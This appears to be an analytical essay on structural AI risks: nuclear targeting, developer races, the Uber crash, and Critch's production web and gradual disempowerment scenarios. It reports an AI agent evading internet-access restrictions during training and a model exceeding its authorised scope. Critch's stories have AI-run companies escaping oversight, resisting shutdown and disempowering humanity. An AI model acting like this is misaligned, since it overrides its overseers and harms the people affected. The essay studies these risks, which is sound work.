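A navy that can find even half of the submarines gains almost nothing, which supports the sceptics. But if it can find 90% of them, the threshold falls from 90% to 62%, although the strike would still fail about two times in three. If one breakthrough in sensing exposed all the submarines together, the threshold could fall much more suddenly than the table suggests.

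Each government also has to consider the other's threshold. Suppose each knows that threshold but not how worried the other is, so it treats every level of worry from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If both thresholds are 90%, each sees only a 10% chance of attack, and both wait. Lowering the thresholds to 30% raises that chance to 70%, and both strike. Real leaders would know more about each other, but the example shows how better targeting can create the fear that makes a first strike seem sensible.

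If only one country has better targeting, its rival also puts the probability of an attack at 70%. The rival's own threshold is still 90%, so it doesn't strike first. But it has good reason to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, because it may lose them if it waits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers in this position would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. A false alarm could then start a war that neither side wanted.

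This can happen even if the better targeting does not exist. Kallenborn (2019) points out in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* that in a crisis neither side would know whether the other could find its weapons. If one country sent its bombers to other airfields to protect them, the other might think it was preparing to attack. Pimpale likewise expects countries to enlarge their arsenals and shorten the time for decisions before anyone has finished building the new systems. The technical difficulties may therefore deter an attacker without reassuring its rival, which can't see how unsure the attacker is.

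Like the two firms in the assurance game, the two governments do best if both hold back, but each has to trust the other. With the original payoffs, a government waits if it is at least 10% confident that the other will not attack. With better targeting, it needs to be at least 70% confident. Reliable communication could therefore help by raising confidence, even if neither government gave up any sensors.

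### Whether any delegation failed

No AI system decides anything in this story and, unlike in Critch's flash war stories, people don't need AI to watch for an attack. An AI system that served its government perfectly would find more of the enemy's weapons, which would lower the threshold for a first strike further. If the enemy then made its weapons harder to find, the threshold would rise again, even with the same governments and the same AI. The incentive account explains the danger well if it includes what each government believes about the other.

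Analysing data is itself a delegated task, and the strong form could be defended on that basis. In Atlantic Net, for instance, the Royal Navy will rely on software to sort sounds it would otherwise have to sort itself. But in the nuclear case, the danger arises because this delegation succeeds. Two rival governments that both used such systems would count as a multi/multi case, but one government with one system could create much the same pressure, and the systems need not interact. If a country reacts to a system that its rival hasn't built yet, nobody has delegated the task at all.

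Poor delegation could also cause a nuclear war. An analysis system might mistake decoys for launchers and report that it had found the whole arsenal. A government that believed the report might attack and suffer full retaliation. That would be a control failure between one principal and one system. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI system's claim of complete certainty. If she is right, this failure is less likely than a gradual loss of confidence on both sides.

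The leader who ordered the first strike would be to blame for the war, and a deliberate nuclear strike would not count as structural under the fuller of Google DeepMind's two definitions. But the risk rises before anyone gives an order, and a different leader with the same information would face much the same choice. The increased risk is therefore structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, even if the strike itself is a crime. Governments that build tracking systems may share some of the blame, since they can foresee how a rival will react.

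The claim could be narrowed to harms that arise through decisions by AI systems. Nuclear targeting would then no longer be a counterexample, but the claim would leave out one of the original examples of structural risk. It would also depend on what counts as a decision. Critch and Krueger describe AI systems as collections of "automated decision-making units", and software that labels a sound as a submarine makes a kind of decision. If labelling counts, nuclear targeting is a counterexample again. Counting only choices of action would exclude it, but pricing programs would still be a problem for the narrower claim because they choose prices and harm buyers by serving sellers well.

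The narrower claim could also lead governments to neglect part of the problem. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Both countries could keep to this sensible limit on delegation while using AI to search for each other's missiles, and a human leader would still face the lower threshold.

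Limits on what each side can find or shoot down would deal with the threshold more directly. Pimpale suggests a treaty that caps satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he thinks a leading country would have no incentive to join. That seems too strong, because a rival on hair-trigger alert would endanger the leading country too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, as evidence that rivals can sometimes manage a destabilising technology together.

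### Jobs, markets, privacy and recordings

Delegation plays a large part in labour displacement, but the delegation doesn't have to fail. When an employer gives a clerk's work to an AI system, the clerk loses the job because the system does the work well enough. If the system kept making serious mistakes, the employer might have to hire the clerk back. This job loss takes only one employer and one system. Wages across an occupation fall only if many employers do the same, but their systems don't have to interact. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute the harm to the stronger incentive AI creates to replace workers with machines.

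Market concentration requires even less delegation. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and almost nothing to copy. The development cost is $1,000 per customer for a company with a million customers, but $10 for one with a hundred million. The larger company would have this advantage even if its customers used the model only for entertainment and delegated no work to it.

Loss of privacy can involve delegation that works or delegation that fails. A company might use AI to work out from other people's photographs where someone has been. The company gets what it wants, and the person in the photographs has delegated nothing. If an assistant sends its user's private messages to the wrong person, that is a control failure. Even when no system is running, people can also lose some of their freedom to go unobserved. Someone who knows that cameras can recognise faces may avoid a demonstration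 even when the police have switched the software off.

Delegation matters least when people stop believing true recordings. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the film is an AI fake. Neither the recording nor the lie has to involve AI. The lie works because viewers know that convincing fakes are possible. Some people did delegate the making of earlier fakes to AI, but the better the systems did that job, the more believable the denial is.

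In this example the politician is to blame. But viewers may also doubt a genuine film when nobody has lied to them about it, and then it is hard to say who is to blame. Making AI systems more obedient or better at cooperating would not restore viewers' trust. Cameras that digitally sign their recordings might help, because they would give viewers a reason to believe genuine recordings.

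## The race between AI developers

An AI developer that expects a rival to finish first has a reason to spend less time on safety. This is the strongest case for the incentive account, because people decide how much to test a system and when to release it, and they would feel the same pressure even if they wrote all the code by hand.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

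A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins, so cutting corners gains little.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the true state of AI research in 2013, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × se/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and is now more likely to cause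 a disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice depends on its advantage over the second team, Δ. To catch up, the second team would have to choose a safety level Δ below the leader's. It would then get s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to catch up. When Δ is close to zero, the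 leader therefore takes almost no precautions.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more knowledge usually make the race more dangerous, but there are exceptions. When µ is 1 and e is 0.5, the risk with two teams is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. When µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

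Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Each of these changes what a team gains by taking risks.

The disaster itself would be a control failure, so an AI system that always served its principal would prevent it. But a team in the model knows the chance of failure and accepts it to win, and only incentives explain that choice. Failed coordination between AI systems does not contribute to the disaster, because the race ends when the first system is built.

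### What the model leaves out

In the model, every precaution slows a team down. Real precautions sometimes make up for the delay by attracting customers, who want a product that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. Suppose safety slows a team down only half as much, so that the team with the highest c − s/2 wins. This has the same effect as doubling µ. The risk falls from 50% to zero when there are two teams, e = 1 and nobody's capability is known. The race therefore mainly threatens the kinds of safety that customers don't pay for, such as protection for third parties.

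Leaving out third parties makes the model too optimistic in another way. In the model, no team wins anything if there is a disaster, yet teams still take risks. A real developer might survive an accident that mostly hurt other people, so it could have even less reason to be careful.

The model also assumes a single race with one winner. Actual developers release one system after another, see each other's accidents and can respond to a rival's caution by being cautious themselves. Repeated interaction helps sellers keep prices high, and it might help developers keep safety standards high, provided they can see whether a rival has lowered its own.

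### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that feature off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress the new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

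The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, finished its inquiry nine months after that account appeared. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more complicated explanation. The sensors did pick up the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time the label changed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

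Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, and by then it was too late. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements.

Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for disabling it. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. However, Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing that December. It could probably have solved them before the crash if it had been willing to wait.

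The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber's poor safety culture also contributed. The company had no safety division and rarely checked the videos of its operators. The NTSB did not mention competitors or the chief executive in its findings.

The best evidence of trading safety for speed is Uber's decision, about five months before the crash, to put one operator in each car instead of two. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the work and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. But Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, so competition evidently did not force every developer to drop the second operator.

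Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, blamed complacency. He thought Uber had removed the second person because the tests were going so well. He refused to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". Competition can add to complacency, since a company in a hurry is more easily convinced that a precaution is unnecessary. Zwetsloot and Dafoe may be right about the engineers' motives, but the official investigation does not confirm their account.

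On either explanation, the case involved one principal and one system. The car mostly did what Uber had designed it to do, and the woman it killed was a third party.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is very close to the model's result that, when capabilities are public, the leader of a race can be only as safe as its lead allows.

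By August, developers were pausing some training anyway. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

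These pauses are evidence against a simple version of the incentive account, in which nobody slows down alone. They fit the model better, because teams in the model can take some precautions. The model also assumes that teams know the risk in advance, whereas OpenAI learned from its own incidents that the risk was higher than it had thought. Some of this caution was in OpenAI's own interest, because a product that ignores its limits would have hurt the company's customers. A pause that a developer continued while a rival overtook it would be much stronger evidence against the model.

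On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared.

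A company has reason to keep a promise to match a rival's caution in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in the assurance game gets harder with more companies. With one rival, a company needed to be two-thirds confident that the rival would be cautious. With six companies, if a single defector could spoil the result, each would need to be about 92% confident in each of the other five (0.922⁵ ≈ 0.67), assuming they decide independently.

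Evaluators could provide some of that confidence, but could also make the race worse by revealing how close the competitors are, since shared knowledge of capabilities usually raises the risk in the model. Reporting only on safety measures would avoid most of this problem, though tests for dangerous abilities inevitably reveal something about capability.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord has no legal force. Five days later, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

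Voluntary measures have not worked well for self-driving cars. The US road safety regulator asked developers to submit safety self-assessments. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended making the assessments compulsory and having the regulator evaluate them. The incentive account supports the same advice for AI companies, since a rule that binds all of them removes the competitive advantage of skipping safety measures.

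### Races in ARCHES

Critch and Krueger list unsafe development races among their hazardous social conditions and think teams may take irresponsible risks even if they know how hard it is to make the systems safe. A race can contribute to almost any of the disasters in ARCHES. Hurried developers may fail to notice that a system is dangerously powerful or that its goals are wrong. They also have less time to secure it against theft or accidental release. A military group that is losing might deploy a dangerous system on purpose.

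Critch and Krueger use the delegation grid to organise research on how people can understand, instruct and control AI systems. They don't assign races to any of its cells. Their remedy for races is to reduce competing teams' incentives to take unacceptable risks, which fits the incentive account. Better tools for controlling AI would still help, because safety would then take fewer resources.

### When AI systems do the research

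Delegation may matter more as developers hand the research itself over to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude had produced over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

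These are the companies' own measurements, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervise that work. The share of code is weak evidence of who had the ideas or how much faster the research went. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

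An independent test also found a gap between engineering and research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Delegating even part of AI research to AI systems could change the race. If AI research speeds up further AI research, a small lead may grow into a large one, and the leader could then put more time into safety. But if every developer can buy or copy equally good AI researchers, leads may shrink and the pressure to cut corners will grow. Delegation also removes a human check. An engineer who thinks a test is too short can object or refuse to sign off, but an AI system that replaces the engineer may do neither. Uber similarly lost a second observer when it removed the second operator.

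This still doesn't make the race a failure of multi/multi delegation. Each company's research systems work for that company and need not interact with anyone else's. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, so people also decide how hard to race. If companies let AI systems decide when a new model was safe enough to release, systems that faithfully served their companies would face the same dilemma and take the same safety shortcuts. They could do better than people only if they were better at making agreements and checking that their rivals kept them.

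## Companies run by AI: the production web and gradual disempowerment

AI developers have handed research to their systems but say that people still direct it. In Critch's production web story, companies in every industry hand over their management as well. He tells four versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Each ends in human extinction, with no single person, company or AI system as the main cause.

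### Four versions of the production web

The first version begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flows, messages and office politics and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff and settle disputes by itself. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so they automate too, and some replace even the chief executive.

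Highly automated companies can close deals faster, and they begin to form their own economy. It includes construction firms, utilities, materials suppliers and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these companies need nothing from companies outside their network. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

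At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. The courts can't easily help, since antitrust cases are based on harm to consumers and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

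In another version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries loosen their rules too or lose importance. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

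The fourth version is much faster. A company releases free software for organisations that negotiate and trade by themselves in a new digital currency. By day 60 there are dozens of them, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They run news sites that praise them, build as many as 100,000 free houses a day, and give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise call for regulation. In the second year, three of the organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

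Critch's stories differ in the order in which jobs disappear, how banks behave and how fast events happen, but in all of them competition rewards companies for removing people. Critch wrote the stories to have this in common, so their agreement isn't evidence that real economies would behave the same way. Industries that automated in different orders would provide better evidence, if people ended up with equally little control in all of them.

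### Processes that survive a change of cast

Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because different participants can carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The person in front chooses the route, but people can take turns leading without changing where the group eats. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

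A robust process probably has a control loop, which is feedback that corrects departures from its usual course. Competitive pressure has this effect in the production web, because a company that keeps its human managers loses business to faster rivals until it automates or becomes insignificant. The pressure is the same whether managers or engineers are replaced first, so one can predict the general result without knowing the details. Critch warns against thinking of the process itself as an agent, since the result can happen without anyone wanting it.

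The strength of the loop depends on the penalty for resisting it. If human management raised a company's costs by 1%, loyal customers or a small subsidy could keep the company in business, but they could hardly make up for a tenfold difference. One commenter on Critch's post thought he had overestimated this penalty, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. Critch cites research on races to the top as well as to the bottom, and thinks some RAAPs are good. For example, he supports a proposal for a competitive market in regulation, which might keep up with new technology better than governments do.

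Critch gives two explanations of the extinction in his stories. In the agent-focused one, many agents together destroyed humanity, and each played a significant part, though none was mainly responsible. In the agent-agnostic one, pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people from control and eventually caused their extinction. He thinks the two explanations are as compatible as a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the human body.

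Focusing on the agents suggests making every one of them strongly averse to pushing people aside, while focusing on the process suggests reducing competitive pressure and giving companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Critch, who helped create the delegation grid, considers both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary", so he does not rely on delegation alone even for his own worst case.

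### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments that the companies in the story must be failing their own shareholders. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would use the proceeds for what they wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear from the economy if every machine had that goal. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought the story described ordinary misalignment between each system and its owner.

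Critch's story supports reading it as a control failure between one principal and one system. He writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", which their makers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software. On this reading, shareholders wanted income and got a system built for production.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that tiny imperfections can add up over many decisions. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owner wants and the losses compound, only 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left after 10,000 decisions. The assumption that losses compound is doubtful, because a system that detected the drift could correct it.

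Critch also explained how the drift might begin. An automated chief executive at first consults its board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to consult it less. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but the boards fail to agree to do so, and Critch suggests antitrust law is one obstacle.

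This is the dilemma of the two firms that give up human review, and the AI in it is obedient. Competition forces the board into a choice that weakens control, much as the firms in the assurance game would not pay to repair their unreliable delegates. The example therefore shows that incentives can explain a control failure.

Christiano doubted that the chief executive was well aligned. He considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, or when it won't return its owner's property when asked. He agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't see the danger themselves, warn their boards and broker an agreement with each other. In a true dilemma, though, they would need a way to enforce that agreement.

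Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the model of the AI race, thought governments could enforce it. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, and China's was more than $14 trillion. These few powers had regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, they would learn that everyone was about to die, themselves included, and would have a strong motive to prevent it. Shulman accepted that competition is the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems so much freedom, but he thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its owner would remove most of the risk.

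Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century from a race between two or more cultures, compared with at most about a 3% chance of a single power taking over the world. These are personal estimates, and neither side offered a calculation that could settle the question.

### The cost of looking after people

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far a company would fall behind if it kept serving people. Christiano thought it would fall behind only slightly in an automated economy. In his example, most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one person reinvests 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

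The loss may be even smaller. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the person keeps 10,000^(0.95/0.99) ÷ 10,000, or 69%, of their original share of total wealth, and is about 6,900 times richer than at the start. They could spend 5% of a rapidly growing income and hardly notice the effects of competition.

But the result depends heavily on how much people spend. Christiano put the world's savings rate at about 25%. If people reinvest only that share and automated companies reinvest everything, people are 10 times richer by the time the companies are 10,000 times richer. People who started with as much wealth as the companies would then have a thousandth as much. They can still live well if prices stay the same, but not if the companies bid against them for land and energy.

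Critch agreed that supporting humanity would take few resources in the long run. He worried more about the early years, when companies with no aim except growth might overtake other companies before anyone regulated them. He also thought that companies could bargain more easily over simple aims, such as producing more, than over complicated ones, such as protecting everything people value. The parts of different societies that specialised in production might therefore cooperate so well that they overwhelmed the societies they came from.

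Christiano asked for a concrete example. He wanted to know why competition would favour an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese competitor, when one that sold them would do better. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. This answer explains why they would trade with each other, but not why their trade would deprive people of anything.

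Rohin Shah wrote that the production web story depends on both poor coordination and poor alignment, and would stop being plausible if people greatly reduced either. Critch agreed. On that reading, the story supports neither the delegation account nor the incentive account by itself, because either better-aligned systems or weaker competition would prevent the ending.

They continued to disagree about what researchers should do. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on making AI do what customers want, so he thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying bargaining and cooperation. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet and it would be hard to expand the field quickly. Customers might also be happy with systems that only appeared to do a good job, in which case commercial pressure would not make the systems safe.

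Christiano's objection only explains why AI systems would protect shareholders. A system that served shareholders perfectly would keep the air breathable, because they need to breathe too. It would not have the same reason to feed people who owned no shares and whose work nobody needed.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from this loss of usefulness. Krueger, who helped devise the delegation grid, is a co-author. The paper argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. The second is that these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so an institution that treats people too badly damages itself. The second reason is easy to overlook because it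 has held in every society so far. If AI can do all these things more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

People matter to the economy as both workers and customers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most people's spending depends on what they earn from work. Unless somebody redistributes the profits, people whose labour AI replaces will lose that income, and companies will have less reason to make what they want. Employers may stop training people for a job even before AI can do it, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

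Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment because, as the earlier calculation about savings shows, people could become ten times richer and still be outbid.

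Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, because they depend less on taxing them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove this check on rulers, and AI surveillance might detect a revolt before it began. If AI also wrote and interpreted most laws, citizens might need its help to understand their rights.

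In the argument about culture, ideas compete for people's attention. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers and could discover far more quickly what people find hard to resist. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot brought out a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. They posted their conversations, which became training data, and other companies' models can now easily produce the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it.

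Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, government and culture may not keep one another in check, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. AI companies have a similar reason to resist regulation, and success would make them richer and better able to resist further regulation.

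A remedy in one area can also weaken people's position in another. For example, a government could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. People would then depend on the government to live, but would have less power to make it trustworthy because it would no longer depend on them for revenue. Similarly, a government that controls what AI may publish in order to protect culture could use that control to silence its critics.

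### Delegation, competition and bargaining power

Lost bargaining power is a separate problem from poor delegation and stronger competition. Suppose that schools and courts cost a government 10 a year and raise its revenue from working citizens by 15. Even a selfish government would pay for them. If AI takes over four-fifths of the work, the same services bring in only 3, and the selfish government saves 7 by closing them. This happens even though the government has no rivals and its AI systems work perfectly. Oil states suggest that something similar can happen without AI.

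Citizens lose their usefulness when employers and governments delegate their work to AI, but as with the clerk who loses a job to AI, the delegation succeeds for the employer or government. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift away from human interests can occur even if each AI system follows "the local specification of its goals". Christiano might answer that a system can follow a specification and still fail its owner. But an army's AI would belong to the government, so it could serve its owner perfectly and still leave citizens unable to resist.

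Competition makes it hard to stop replacing people with AI. A company that keeps its staff has higher costs than one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers may fear that an enemy using AI will act faster. Without competition, the replacement would probably be slower, but it might continue, because rulers would still have a reason to prefer officials who never take bribes or challenge authority.

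The strong form of the delegation claim fits this case poorly because, although there are many principals and many systems, the harm does not depend on their systems coordinating badly. The incentive account fits better, provided that it includes both the pressure of competition and what powerful people gain by keeping others well and free.

Christiano's shareholders might be safer than other people, but their safety also depends on bargaining power, because a share is worth something only while a court or government enforces the owner's claim. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting in a very strong position. But the aristocrats lost influence without starving, so the example is better evidence of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

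Retired people are a possible counterexample to the argument, but they show only that individuals can keep influence without being economically useful, not that a whole population can. Many of them no longer work or fight, yet democratic governments pay their pensions and compete for their votes. Their votes matter because working people run and defend the institutions that count them, and because most workers expect to retire one day. Neither condition would hold in a country where nobody's work mattered.

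Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies including compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. They also suggest giving people AI delegates that can argue for their interests at machine speed. A delegate would help someone who has rights but can't keep up with the negotiations, though it would help much less if the other side no longer needed anything from that person, since even an excellent delegate would then have little to offer or withhold.

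### Resistance and recovery

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. He criticises both the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his view, both assume that technology determines what happens and include only feedback that makes matters worse.

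Jedlička points out that people act on what they believe about a technology, just as depositors who believe a false rumour can start a run that ruins a sound bank. If enough people expected AI to make them powerless, they might organise against it long before it could. He uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of sudden social break, caused by people anticipating very advanced AI rather than by its arrival.

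Workers have organised against new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones. But he also expects that people who work for AI companies or depend on them would defend the technology, which could cause a serious conflict between the two groups.

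His criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues write little about unions, parties or protest movements, and they deal with revolution mainly by arguing that AI surveillance could prevent it. But they do consider some corrective feedback. They discuss redistribution and regulation as attempts to correct the problem, along with how these might backfire, and they believe that people can still intervene.

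Machine-breaking is also a weak precedent because, as Jedlička acknowledges, its direct effects were short-lived. Strikes work because employers lose something when people stop working, and the screenwriters had this leverage because studios still needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, each further step in automation weakens that leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the harm is still hard to see, so Jedlička's point about expectations matters more than his precedents.

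Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies. He expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different effects, which could give people other countries to learn from or move to. Kulveit and colleagues also expect uneven adoption, but they fear that the countries that give people the least power would have the strongest economies. The size of this advantage matters a great deal, and neither side measures it.

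Even if people lost most of their influence, they might get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating to AI does not by itself show that people have lost power permanently. People can hand over much of their authority and still keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system and institutions able to change the arrangement. Showing that the loss is permanent would require explaining how each realistic way back had disappeared. The AI developers that paused their training in 2026 evidently still had a way back. Critch's third version describes what losing it might look like, since the government could end the arrangement only by civil war.

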